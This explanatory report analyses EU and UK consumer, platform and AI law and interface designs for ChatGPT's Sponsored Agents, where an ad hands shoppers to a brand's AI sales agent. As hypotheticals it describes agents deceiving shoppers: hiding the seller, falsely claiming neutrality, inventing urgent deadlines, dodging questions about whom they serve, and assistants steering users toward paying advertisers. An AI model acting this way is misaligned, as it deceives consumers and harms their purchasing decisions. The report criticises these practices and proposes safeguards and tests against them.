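OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents for American advertisers only, so nobody has yet tested one against European law. If a mattress company used one to sell to a shopper in Dublin, EU consumer law would apply even if the company had no office in Europe. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law on misleading sales tactics, covers any trader who targets consumers in the EU, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes in proposing to replace it. The chat would also fall under the AI Act, which covers telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and under older laws on consumer protection and online services, which cover telling them who is selling.

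### Hiding the seller

Under Article 7 of the directive, a trader unlawfully misleads people if it fails to identify the commercial intent of what it is doing, the intent isn't already apparent from the context, and the omission is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

That phrase covers more than buying. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a laptop promotion at an Italian supermarket, the EU's Court of Justice held that it also covers deciding to enter a shop. Clicking an ad that opens a sales chat seems similar, so in the weak version of the mattress handoff, with its pale grey "Partner" label, the company could break the rule before its agent recommends anything. In the clear version, the company's name on the card and the permanent line in the chat make the intent apparent.

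The FTC can act when an ad misleads a significant minority, but the test under the EU directive is whether it would mislead the average consumer, whom courts assume to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a grey label misled one shopper in five, the company might have a better chance of defending it in the EU than in the United States. That defence could still fail, because judges decide how the average consumer would react and don't need a survey. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice also accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions.

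A clearly labelled ad that opens a chat resembling the assistant's would raise questions under Article 6, on misleading actions. The article covers misleading shoppers about who a trader is, what its motives are, and whether anyone else approves of the product. An agent that let the shopper believe ChatGPT was recommending the $1,100 mattress could break this rule, even though the shopper knew they had clicked an ad. An agent could also break it by claiming to be "going purely by what you've told me" while following an order to promote that mattress.

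The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they affected anyone's decision. One entry bans paid promotion in "editorial content in the media" unless the trader makes the payment clear. This ban fits a sponsored question in a news site's chatbot better than a card in ChatGPT, because it is unclear whether an assistant's answers are editorial content in the media.

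Another entry bans search results that hide paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. This is unlikely to affect a manufacturer whose agent offers only its own range, but a comparison site's agent could break the rule if it put a mattress first because the maker had paid and didn't tell the user. The blacklist also bans rushing people into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. An agent that falsely said it could hold a price for only ten more minutes would break the law even if OpenAI had clearly labelled the chat.

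The mattress company would be responsible for its agent's claims. OpenAI is also a trader and might be responsible for the label and the look of the chat, which it controls. When several EU countries act together against a widespread breach, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Penalties in purely national cases vary.

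### Naming the advertiser

The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 has a simpler rule. Under Article 6, people must be able to recognise a commercial communication as such and identify the person or company on whose behalf it is made. The term includes any form of communication designed to promote goods or services, so it would cover the mattress card and probably every message in which the agent promotes a mattress.

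This is the closest EU law comes to a duty to reveal whom an agent acts for. A shopper who saw only the word "Sponsored" would know that the chat is advertising but not whose. The directive doesn't specify how long the company's name must stay on screen, so showing it once above a long chat might be enough.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive partly fills this gap. When a trader describes a product and its price in a way that lets someone buy it, the trader must identify itself and any trader it acts for, unless the context makes this apparent. The agent would therefore have to make the company's identity clear when it recommends the $1,100 model, which is when a shopper who has forgotten the label most needs to know it.

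Each EU country has written the e-Commerce Directive into its own law and sets its own penalties. An online business based in the EU generally follows the rules of its home country, which for OpenAI's European company is Ireland. This home-country rule does not cover an American mattress company with no base in the EU, though national advertising laws may still apply to it.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT

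Article 26 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) would work well for handoffs. It requires online platforms to mark each ad clearly as an ad when it appears, name the advertiser and anyone else who paid for it, and explain the main reasons why the user is seeing it. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A pale grey link back to the assistant at the foot of the sales chat might breach this ban.

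Articles 25 and 26 of the DSA apply only to online platforms, which it defines as services that store information at a user's request and distribute it to the public. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A search engine has to follow these articles only if it is also an online platform. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as Very Large Online Platforms on the same day, so the articles clearly apply to them.

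OpenAI might be running an online platform inside ChatGPT. It stores advertisers' cards and agents and shows them to large numbers of people, somewhat as a social network does with companies' pages. But the agent writes its replies for one person in a private chat, which is hard to describe as distributing information to the public. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled the question. Even if Article 25 applies, it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, so consumer law would still largely govern a misleading handoff.

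*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists ChatGPT's other duties as a very large search engine: risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, independent audits, access to data and transparency reports. ChatGPT had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risks a company must assess include harm to consumer protection, and it must consider how its advertising systems contribute to them. If OpenAI brought Sponsored Agents to Europe, it might therefore have to find out whether they confuse people and have an auditor check its work.

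These duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only some of the people who use ChatGPT there. An assistant can explain foam and springs without searching the web, and it is unclear whether an ad below such an answer, or the sales chat it opens, is part of the search function.

Very large search engines that show ads must also keep a public archive of them, with each ad's content, its advertiser and who paid. An ad stays there until a year after it last appears. Researchers could use the archive to find every card the mattress company had run, but they probably wouldn't learn what its agent told people. Publishing the agent's instructions would reveal more about how the company sells without exposing shoppers' messages, as publishing the chats would, but the DSA doesn't clearly require it.

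### What "I am an AI" leaves out

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction with it. At a handoff, that would be the start of the chat with the brand agent. The provider could be OpenAI, which apparently supplies the technology, or the mattress company if it offers the agent under its own name.

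Article 50 requires no notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A shopper who has just come from ChatGPT probably expects another chatbot, so the article may require nothing at the handoff unless the company suggests that a person is typing, for example by calling the agent "Sophie from the sleep team".

Article 50 requires an agent to disclose that it is an AI, but not whom it serves. An agent that opens with "Hello, I'm an AI assistant. What position do you sleep in?" would fully satisfy the rule, although ChatGPT, a mattress manufacturer and a comparison site could all use the same words. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) states that the purpose is to help people recognise when they are interacting with AI or looking at content it has made. *EU finalises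 transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, also describes Article 50 as requiring "transparency about AI".

Article 50 leaves other disclosure duties in place, so telling users that they are talking to an AI would not excuse the mattress company for hiding its name. The chatbot could disclose both what it is and whom it works for by saying, "I'm an AI that works for the mattress company."

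The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but changed little about when Article 50 starts. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes one grace period, which gives these dates:

- **Telling people they are dealing with an AI, Article 50(1):** 2 August 2026.
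- **Marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it, Article 50(2):** 2 August 2026 for new systems, and 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August.
- **Telling people about emotion recognition, Article 50(3), and labelling deepfakes and some published text, Article 50(4):** 2 August 2026.

All of Article 50 of the EU AI Act now applies. The marking rule requires marks that software can read, so a shopper would not learn about a sponsor from them. The rule on emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's voice. It could apply to a sales agent that detects hesitation in a shopper's voice, but not to one that infers hesitation from typed words.

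The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready.

The AI Act separately bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator would have to show that the technique seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably not cover persuading someone to overpay by $200 for a mattress, but it might cover persuading someone in debt to take out a ruinous loan.

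### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Act would keep the directive's bans and apply them directly in all 27 countries, without each having to pass its own version. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, seems to have taken a position yet.

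Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that it would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore not matter whether ChatGPT is an online platform. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the blacklist would grow to 62 practices, including ten dark patterns. One of the ten is making it seem that the highlighted option is the consumer's only choice. This could cover a handoff screen with a bright "Continue" button and no visible way back to the assistant.

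Article 26 deals directly with AI agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, calls one of the article's clauses a "duty of loyalty". If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The consumer would have to approve that purchase even if they had told the agent to buy things without asking.

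This sounds like a remedy for the handoff, but it covers only software that can take legally binding actions for its user, such as concluding a contract. Three versions of the mattress purchase show how much depends on that:

- The Sponsored Agent recommends a mattress and links to the company's website, where the shopper buys it. Article 26 probably doesn't apply, because the agent only persuades.
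- The Sponsored Agent can place the order itself. Article 26 probably applies, since the lawyers think it covers a retailer's own shopping assistant. They report that the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, mention a merchant's product preferences, so an order to favour the $1,100 model might have to be disclosed.
- ChatGPT buys the mattress for the shopper and receives a commission. This is the case the clause fits best, and ChatGPT would have to reveal the commission and ask before buying.

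Dolejš cites Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission used, as saying that the disclosure duty should keep AI agents from becoming "double agents". A double agent pretends to serve one principal while serving another, whereas a brand agent serves only the seller, and the risk is that the shopper doesn't know it. Legislators could cover both problems by extending the duty to agents that recommend purchases without making them.

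The proposal contains a suitable model in its rules for influencers, who would have to disclose their commercial intent in each communication, using the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". It defines influencers by their popularity with an audience, which presumably excludes a mattress chatbot. If the same rule applied to brand agents, a label above the first message would no longer be enough.

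The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some breaches that span several countries. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, so even if it were agreed at the end of 2027, traders would have until about the end of 2028 to comply. The text may also change a lot. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a first assessment from the day the text was published, leaves open whether the law would protect people well from AI agents.

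### Britain's rules

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced regulations that had copied the EU directive, and it keeps many of the same rules, including bans on misleading actions, hidden commercial intent and undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content. It is stricter than the directive about what a trader must include when inviting someone to buy. The trader must say who it is and whom it is acting for, unless the context makes this clear. A regulator no longer has to show that leaving this information out was likely to affect a consumer's decision. A mattress agent that gave a model and a price but hid the company behind it could therefore break the law by that omission alone.

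The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce these rules without going to court. It can fine a company up to 10% of its annual global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

In March 2026, the CMA published research on AI agents and consumers, along with advice for businesses. CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) includes agents that recommend products among its examples, and the accompanying summary warns businesses that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the 2024 Act applies to an AI agent's conduct as it does to a human's. A mattress company would therefore be responsible for its agent's promise of a 200-night trial, just as Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

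The advice is not binding, but it indicates what the CMA will look for. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* lists clear disclosure, training and testing, continued monitoring, and quick changes when something goes wrong. Monitoring a Sponsored Agent could be difficult, because a company without full chat logs would struggle to notice if its agent started inventing deadlines. OpenAI could give advertisers sample chats with personal details removed.

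The CMA's research also concerns agents that work for consumers. According to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, the research explores what happens if such an agent puts commercial incentives ahead of the user's interests. This concerns the assistant more than the brand agent. In October, the CMA and three other regulators published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

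British advertisers must also follow an industry code, the CAP Code, under which marketing communications "must be obviously identifiable as such". The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the code. In 2014, it ruled against YouTube videos in which presenters raced to lick the cream off Oreo biscuits. Some presenters had thanked Oreo for making the video possible. The ASA considered this too vague and held that viewers should know a video is advertising before they engage with it.

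On that reasoning, the label "Partner" beside a suggested question would probably fail. Like the thanks to Oreo, it suggests that a company supported the content without revealing that the company controls it. The ASA can have ads withdrawn, publish its rulings, and refer persistent offenders to authorities that can impose penalties, but it cannot fine anyone itself.

### The rules compared

The rule that would help a shopper less at the handoff can carry the larger fine. A mattress company might have a worldwide turnover of €200 million, including €40 million in the EU countries concerned. If it hid that it was the seller, the maximum fine in a joint EU action could be as low as 4% of the €40 million, or €1.6 million. The maximum for failing to reveal that its agent is an AI, which a shopper arriving from ChatGPT already knows, would be €15 million.

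| Rule | AI disclosure | Sponsor disclosure | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Only if hiding the AI would mislead | Yes, unless apparent from the context | Before it affects a decision, probably including the click | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in joint EU actions |
| e-Commerce Directive, Article 6 | No | Yes, including whose ad it is | Not specified | Set by each country |
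| DSA, Article 25 (online platforms) | No | No specific duty; bans deceptive interfaces | Throughout | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA, Article 26 (online platforms) | No | Yes, including who paid | When each ad appears | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA, very large search engines | No | In a public ad archive | Until a year after the ad last appears | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No | By the first interaction | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
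| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (proposed) | No specific duty | Yes, for paid or conflicted agents that can conclude contracts | Before the consumer confirms the contract | 6% of worldwide turnover if the Commission enforces it |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (UK) | Only if hiding the AI would mislead | Yes, unless apparent from the context | Before it affects a decision, and with any invitation to buy | 10% of global turnover |
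| CAP Code (UK) | No specific duty | Yes | Before people engage with the ad | No fine; withdrawal, publicity or referral |

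## Industry rules and interface designs for a clear handoff

The law leaves companies to decide most of what a user sees at a handoff, such as the wording of the label and the position of the back button. The American advertising industry's main guide to disclosing AI is the voluntary *AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework* from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB, 2026), a trade association. It covers little besides AI disclosure. The platform designs the screen, so it has more power than the IAB to make a handoff clear.

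### When the IAB wants a label

The IAB published the first version of its framework in January 2026. It opposes labelling every use of AI, because people may stop reading labels that appear everywhere, or assume that anything without one is real. It wants advertisers to consider instead whether AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about "what is authentic, factual, or human-created". For example, a mattress company doesn't need to label a picture that places a real photo of its mattress in an AI-generated bedroom, but it does if the whole picture is AI-generated. AI-written product descriptions generally don't need a label.

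A chatbot in an ad needs a text notice saying it is an AI if it deals with people "in ways that simulate human interaction". The notice must appear at the start and stay "readily accessible" throughout. This is a weaker requirement than keeping the notice visible, since a notice behind an information button might count.

The second version, published on 18 August, labels chatbots "AI-powered" and pictures and videos "AI-generated", according to PPC Land (2026). For labels in general, advertisers can choose between text and a sparkle icon, which the IAB picked because it is a standard character that needs no licence. Several large platforms already use sparkles for AI features, so a shopper who saw one above the mattress chat might mistake the chat for a ChatGPT feature.

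MarTech's *IAB updates standard for disclosing AI in ads* describes the chatbot rule more narrowly, saying it applies when consumers could reasonably mistake a chatbot for a human representative. On that reading, a mattress company's agent that opens from ChatGPT might not need a label unless it has a human name, such as Sophie. The European Commission's guidelines are stricter. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough, and that a company can skip the notice only if there is "almost no doubt left" that users are dealing with a machine.

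The framework also has a machine-readable layer, built on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard attaches a signed record to a file showing how people and software made and edited it. The IAB adds the field `com.iab.threshold`, which records whether the use of AI was significant enough to need a label, and `com.iab.disclosure`, which records whether the advertiser applied one. A platform could automatically flag any ad that needed a label but had none.

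Anyone can strip this record by taking a screenshot of the ad or saving it again. The record also works better for finished files, such as the picture on the mattress card, than for a chat that the agent writes live. Under the August version, advertisers should set disclosure rules in advance for content that AI generates while an ad is running, and have the system apply them to each output.

The IAB framework makes the advertiser responsible for the label, even if a platform was supposed to display it and failed. A mattress company that followed the framework would therefore be responsible for the label in a chat window that OpenAI designed. The IAB cannot enforce the framework, and advertisers may interpret it differently. In AdExchanger's *IAB’s New AI Regulations Give Advertisers A Starting Point*, Caroline Giegerich, who led the work, acknowledges that three people could have three different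 opinions on whether an ad is deceptive.

### What a label costs in clicks

The IAB argues against labelling everything, citing a study by Anindya Ghose and Hyesoo Lee of New York University and two colleagues at Emory University. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, they compared image ads made by human experts, human-made ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. The fully AI-made ads had click-through rates up to 19% higher than the human-made ones, while the modified ads did no better. Telling people that AI had made an ad cut its click-through rate by 31.5%.

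The field test ran on Google's banner ad network, and the 31.5% drop in clicks is for labelled AI ads compared with unlabelled human-made ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. The label itself may therefore have reduced clicks by more than that. If the human-made ads got 100 clicks, the AI-made ads would have got up to 119 without a label and 68.5 with one, a fall of up to about 42%. This assumes that the labelled ads were fully AI-made and that both comparisons used the same human-made ads.

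Other evidence suggests that labels do not make ads less effective. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* describes an experiment in which 900 Americans saw video ads with one of four kinds of AI label or with none. The labels did not appear to reduce the main measures of ad performance, even when they stayed on screen for the whole ad. However, MediaScience ran the study with its own AI video business, which would benefit from that finding, and if the five groups were equal, each had only 180 people. In a survey reported by PPC Land, 73% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers said that knowing AI had made an ad would either make them more likely to buy or have no effect, but people may not know how they would react to a label.

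None of this measures how many users a label at a handoff would put off. The IAB's notice for chatbots appears when the chat begins, so it cannot reduce clicks on the ad that led there. The banners in the field test were already recognisable as ads, and the label added only that AI had made them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the words "This chatbot works for the mattress company".

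Still, the figure shows why a platform that charges by the click might resist a clearer card, since it has more to lose than the advertiser does. If the mattress card gets 60 clicks at $3 each, the platform earns $180. A label that cut clicks by 31.5% would leave it with about $123. The mattress company might not mind, because it would save about $57, and it would lose no sales if the people who stayed away would only have clicked because they thought the assistant was recommending the mattress.

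### No label for the sponsor

The IAB's framework barely covers sponsor disclosure. The January version mentions that existing law requires advertisers to identify ads, but its table of required disclosures contains only labels about AI, and neither metadata field records which company a chatbot represents. A mattress company's chatbot with "AI-powered" above its first message would satisfy the rule for chatbots without naming the company.

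One test in the August version is whether an ad could give reasonable people a false idea of its "nature, origin, or authenticity". The test concerns whether the use of AI is misleading, so it probably doesn't cover a shopper who mistakes the mattress agent for ChatGPT, since both are AI. That holds even if "origin" is read generously to include the sponsor.

People in the industry have noticed that an accurate label can still omit what matters. In *AI Transparency Won’t Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*, Adams, a researcher at the Advertising Research Foundation, thinks a notice that merely says "AI was used" may not solve the real problem, and counts "the source of accountability" among the things that make disclosure meaningful. The IAB could fix this for brand agents by adding words such as "AI-powered, works for" followed by the company's name. It could also add a metadata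 field for the principal, which would let an assistant display the name automatically.

### OpenAI's principles and "Ask ChatGPT"

OpenAI lists five principles for advertising in ChatGPT. Advertising should help make AI more accessible, ads should not influence answers, conversations should stay private from advertisers, users should have control, and OpenAI should put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It runs ads on separate systems to keep them out of answers, labels them, and displays them apart from the assistant's text.

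Under the principle of user control, people on the free plan can avoid handoffs altogether by turning ads off. This doesn't require payment, but they get fewer messages and lose access to some tools. Subscribers to the low-cost Go plan can't turn ads off. To avoid them, they would have to drop to the free plan and opt out there, or move to a more expensive plan.

It isn't clear how far these principles apply inside a sponsored chat. The mattress agent is meant to influence the shopper, so answer independence can't apply to it. The promise not to optimise for time spent could apply, since a pushy agent might keep a shopper talking for half an hour. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the promise binds advertisers.

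OpenAI could also change its principles. It chose to keep sponsored content separate from answers, but in December 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was considering giving sponsored information preferential treatment in answers.

Outsiders could test answer independence by tracking how often ChatGPT mentions companies before and after they start advertising, and comparing them with similar companies that don't advertise:

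apparent influence = change for new advertisers − change for the others

If mentions of new advertisers rose from 10% to 14% of answers while mentions of the others rose from 10% to 11%, the apparent influence would be 3 percentage points. A small gap would prove little, because companies often start advertising when they launch a product, and the launch itself would also get them mentioned more. A gap near zero across thousands of companies would be reassuring.

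The drawback of this separation is that the assistant can't warn users about ads it can't see. OpenAI addresses this with "Ask ChatGPT", an option in an ad's menu that shares the ad with the assistant. The shopper can then ask whether the mattress company has a good reputation, or whether $1,100 is a fair price. OpenAI promises that advertisers do not influence the replies. ChatGPT can refer back to this conversation in later chats if the user has that setting on.

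This feature is useful to someone who is already suspicious. A shopper who thinks the assistant chose the mattress card has no reason to ask it for an opinion on the card. OpenAI's help page also describes the option only for ads and doesn't mention asking about a Sponsored Agent's messages.

### Before the first message

A platform could make the change of speaker clear with a confirmation step. After clicking the mattress card, the shopper would see a short notice: "You're about to chat with an AI that works for the mattress company. It can't see your earlier conversation. It will see what you write here." Two buttons of equal size would appear below it, "Start chat" and "Stay with ChatGPT".

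The notice delays shoppers by a few seconds, and some turn back before reaching the company's chatbot. If the platform charges for each click on the card, the company pays for these people too, so it would be fairer to charge only for those who start the chat. People who see the notice often may learn to dismiss it unread, as many do with cookie banners.

The telephone experiment offers indirect evidence that a warning helps people notice a change of speaker. But forcing them to respond may add little, because only the warnings that people could ignore had a significant effect in the AI Watchdog experiment. A platform should test the notice with and without the buttons.

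The last two sentences of the notice show users what data will be shared. Everyone in the study of ChatGPT and Expedia assumed that the assistant passes on what users have told it, and this preview would correct that assumption. It might also make some people more relaxed about typing private details.

A preview would be more important under the Ad Context Protocol, where the assistant can describe the shopper's needs to the seller. It could display the exact text, such as "side sleeper, sore back, up to $900", and let the shopper delete the budget before sending the rest. The shopper would have more to read, and the seller may have to ask for whatever the shopper removes. No published study appears to have tested either kind of preview at a handoff.

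### In the sales chat

Opening the seller's chat in a separate window would restore some of the cues people get from arriving at a shop. Smartly's chat ads on Meta's platforms work this way, according to EMARKETER. On a computer, the shopper could keep the assistant's advice open beside the seller's chat and compare them. On a phone, the new window would probably cover the old one, so it would also have to look different. There is no evidence on how much a separate window alone helps people notice the handoff, and Smartly's sales figures don't measure this.

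There is better evidence for giving the seller's agent a different name and look. In the Expedia and Alexa studies, people were better at recognising another company's service when it had a familiar icon or its own voice, though the fame of the brands may have helped. A mattress seller's agent could use the seller's colours and logo, and a name that doesn't resemble "ChatGPT" or "your assistant".

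The platform may not want a seller's agent to look and sound different from its own assistant, because the change could reduce users' trust. In the *Migratable AI* experiment, people trusted later agents somewhat less when their look and voice changed. But those agents were all supposed to be helping the same person, whereas a shopper has good reason to trust a seller's agent differently from an assistant. A scammer could also copy a known company's logo, so the platform would need to verify each business before giving its agent a branded window.

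A label that stays visible takes up only a line on a phone screen and reminds users throughout the chat, whereas they can forget a notice shown beforehand. Nearly everyone in the political chatbot experiment remembered a label that stayed on screen through a short conversation. Users may stop noticing a banner that never changes, so the platform could briefly highlight it whenever the agent recommends a product or links to the checkout. The label should also name the company instead of only reading "Sponsored".

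Labels rarely changed what people bought in the experiments, so platforms shouldn't expect a banner to prevent a persuasive agent from influencing purchases. A banner can still show shoppers whose advice they are following.

The agent should also answer honestly when someone asks whom it works for. If a user asks "Are you still ChatGPT?", a good answer would be "No, I'm an AI that works for the mattress company." This is little burden on the seller and helps anyone who has become unsure. The platform would have to put the rule in instructions that the advertiser can't edit. Otherwise, a company could tell its agent to dodge the question.

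It is also easy to test. A platform could ask the question in 300 different ways, sometimes with typing errors or halfway through a discussion of delivery. If the agent answered correctly every time, the platform could be about 95% confident that the failure rate for questions like these was below 1%, because the upper limit after *n* tests without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. The weakness is that people who feel sure they are talking to ChatGPT won't ask.

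### The way back and a second opinion

A one-tap return would be a button, always in the same place, that takes the shopper back to the assistant's last message. It would help people who realise halfway through that they wanted advice instead of a sales pitch. The mattress company might lose some sales. A platform that charges by the click would lose no revenue directly, since the company has already paid, but it might worry that advertisers would bid less for visitors who leave quickly. Again, there is no published test, but a platform could easily measure how long people take to return to the assistant when asked to.

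The return button would be more useful if it let the shopper bring the agent's messages back to the assistant. "Ask ChatGPT" could appear beside those messages as well as on ads. The shopper could then select the recommendation of the $1,100 mattress and ask the assistant what else is available for $900. The assistant already has the details about the sore back and the partner who overheats, and it can mention rival companies.

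Asking for a neutral comparison made a large difference in Maier and colleagues' flight experiments. It might help less with mattresses if ChatGPT has out-of-date prices or favours famous brands.

A second opinion also has drawbacks. The shopper's exchange with the seller would become part of their ordinary ChatGPT history, which they might not want. Advertisers would be paying OpenAI for visitors whom its assistant might then advise to buy elsewhere. OpenAI would have to let the assistant criticise those advertisers, a harder test of answer independence than keeping ads below the answer.

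### Sponsored Agents against the checklist

The published descriptions of Sponsored Agents cover only some of these designs. The main description is OpenAI's announcement, which Schwartz quotes and includes with OpenAI's picture of the format. A still picture can't show whether a label remains after twenty messages or how the agent answers an awkward question. The screenshot that Kaziukėnas posted in July, which Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, shows the advertiser's tools.

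| Design | What OpenAI has described | What cannot be seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step naming the new principal | The user clicks an ad and chooses to start a labelled conversation | Whether a notice appears before the chat, and whether it names the company |
| Separate window | A separate conversation, but inside ChatGPT | How different the screen looks on a phone |
| Different name and look | The ad carries the advertiser's name and logo | How much control advertisers have over the agent's name and appearance |
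| Label that stays visible | The conversation has a label | Whether it stays on screen in a long chat |
| Agent states whom it serves when asked | Nothing | Whether OpenAI requires it, and how reliably agents comply |
| Preview of shared data | The help page explains that advertisers see only messages sent to them | Whether users see this at the handoff |
| One-tap return | The original conversation stays separate | How many taps it takes to go back |
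| Second opinion | "Ask ChatGPT" works on ads | Whether it works on the agent's messages |

OpenAI has described something relevant to seven of the eight, but most of the details that determine whether they work are unknown. People who see the ads could find out many of these details in an afternoon by opening a Sponsored Agent, scrolling, asking whom it works for and trying to return to the original chat. One chat would not show whether OpenAI requires every agent to answer honestly or this one just happened to. OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing its design rules for the format and results on how many users knew who was speaking.

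### Whether loyalty matters more than labels

Pachal argues that labels miss the main question about AI advice, which is whether the agent is loyal to its user. The argument concerns the sources an assistant uses in its answers. In a study Pachal cites, 86% of shopping answers cited at least one page with a commercial disclosure, such as a note that the site earns a commission on sales. If assistants repeated every disclosure, nearly all shopping answers would have a label, which would tell users very little. Few people check sources anyway. In Pew research that Pachal also cites, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries on only 1% of visits.

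On this view, people use an assistant so that they don't have to check everyone's motives themselves. They want it to give less weight to a mattress review that earns commission. They would be angry to learn later that the assistant had been working for someone else, but that doesn't mean they want to inspect each source beforehand.

This argument is convincing for the assistant but less so for a brand agent. The mattress company's agent is properly loyal to the company, so the shopper needs to know when they have left the assistant. The assistant's loyalty to the shopper matters more before the sales chat, when it gives its first advice, and afterward, when the shopper comes back for a second opinion.

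### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Legal scholars proposed duties of loyalty for online services before chat assistants became common. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that companies holding sensitive information about people who depend on them should have duties resembling those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog went further and proposed barring companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. US Senator Brian Schatz's 2018 Data Care Act included a duty of loyalty but did not pass.

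For a chat assistant, such a duty could be mild or strict. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act has a mild version, which would require an agent that can make purchases to disclose a conflict of interest and get the user's confirmation. A stricter duty would ban an assistant from favouring a company in its advice because that company paid, even if the assistant disclosed the payment. The independence of answers, now a promise, would become a legal requirement, but labelled ads would still be allowed.

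The most demanding version would also cover the handoff, barring a platform from sending a user to a seller if it had good reason to think the seller would serve them badly. For example, it could not show a shopper with a $900 budget an ad for a company whose cheapest mattress costs $1,100. To comply, the platform would have to compare each ad with what the user needs. OpenAI already uses the current conversation to choose ads, so it could probably add such a check without letting ads influence answers.

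Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the best-known objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a business that depends on advertising cannot also put its users first. They also feared that a vague duty would make the business model look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting the size of platforms or how they make money. A defender of the duty could answer that doctors and financial advisers also need to earn a living, and that the law restricts how they do it. OpenAI already promises to put user trust ahead of revenue, so it would be in an awkward position if it argued that companies can't do this.

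It's also hard to decide what loyalty requires. The best mattress for the shopper could be the cheapest one that suits their back, the most durable, or the one with the easiest returns. A court couldn't sensibly rule on every recommendation, but it could deal with clearer cases, such as an assistant that hid a cheaper option because of a commission. Even these would be hard to detect from a single conversation, since a disloyal recommendation looks the same as an honest mistake. A regulator would need to run the same request many times with and without the commission, as Wu and colleagues did with flights.

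A duty of loyalty could not sensibly extend to brand agents. A mattress company's agent that had to put the shopper first would often have to recommend another company, and no business would pay for that. Sellers can instead owe shoppers honesty, including an honest answer about whom the agent serves. The duty of loyalty would make a clear handoff more important, because people who knew the law required ChatGPT to put their interests first would have more reason to believe whatever they read in its window.
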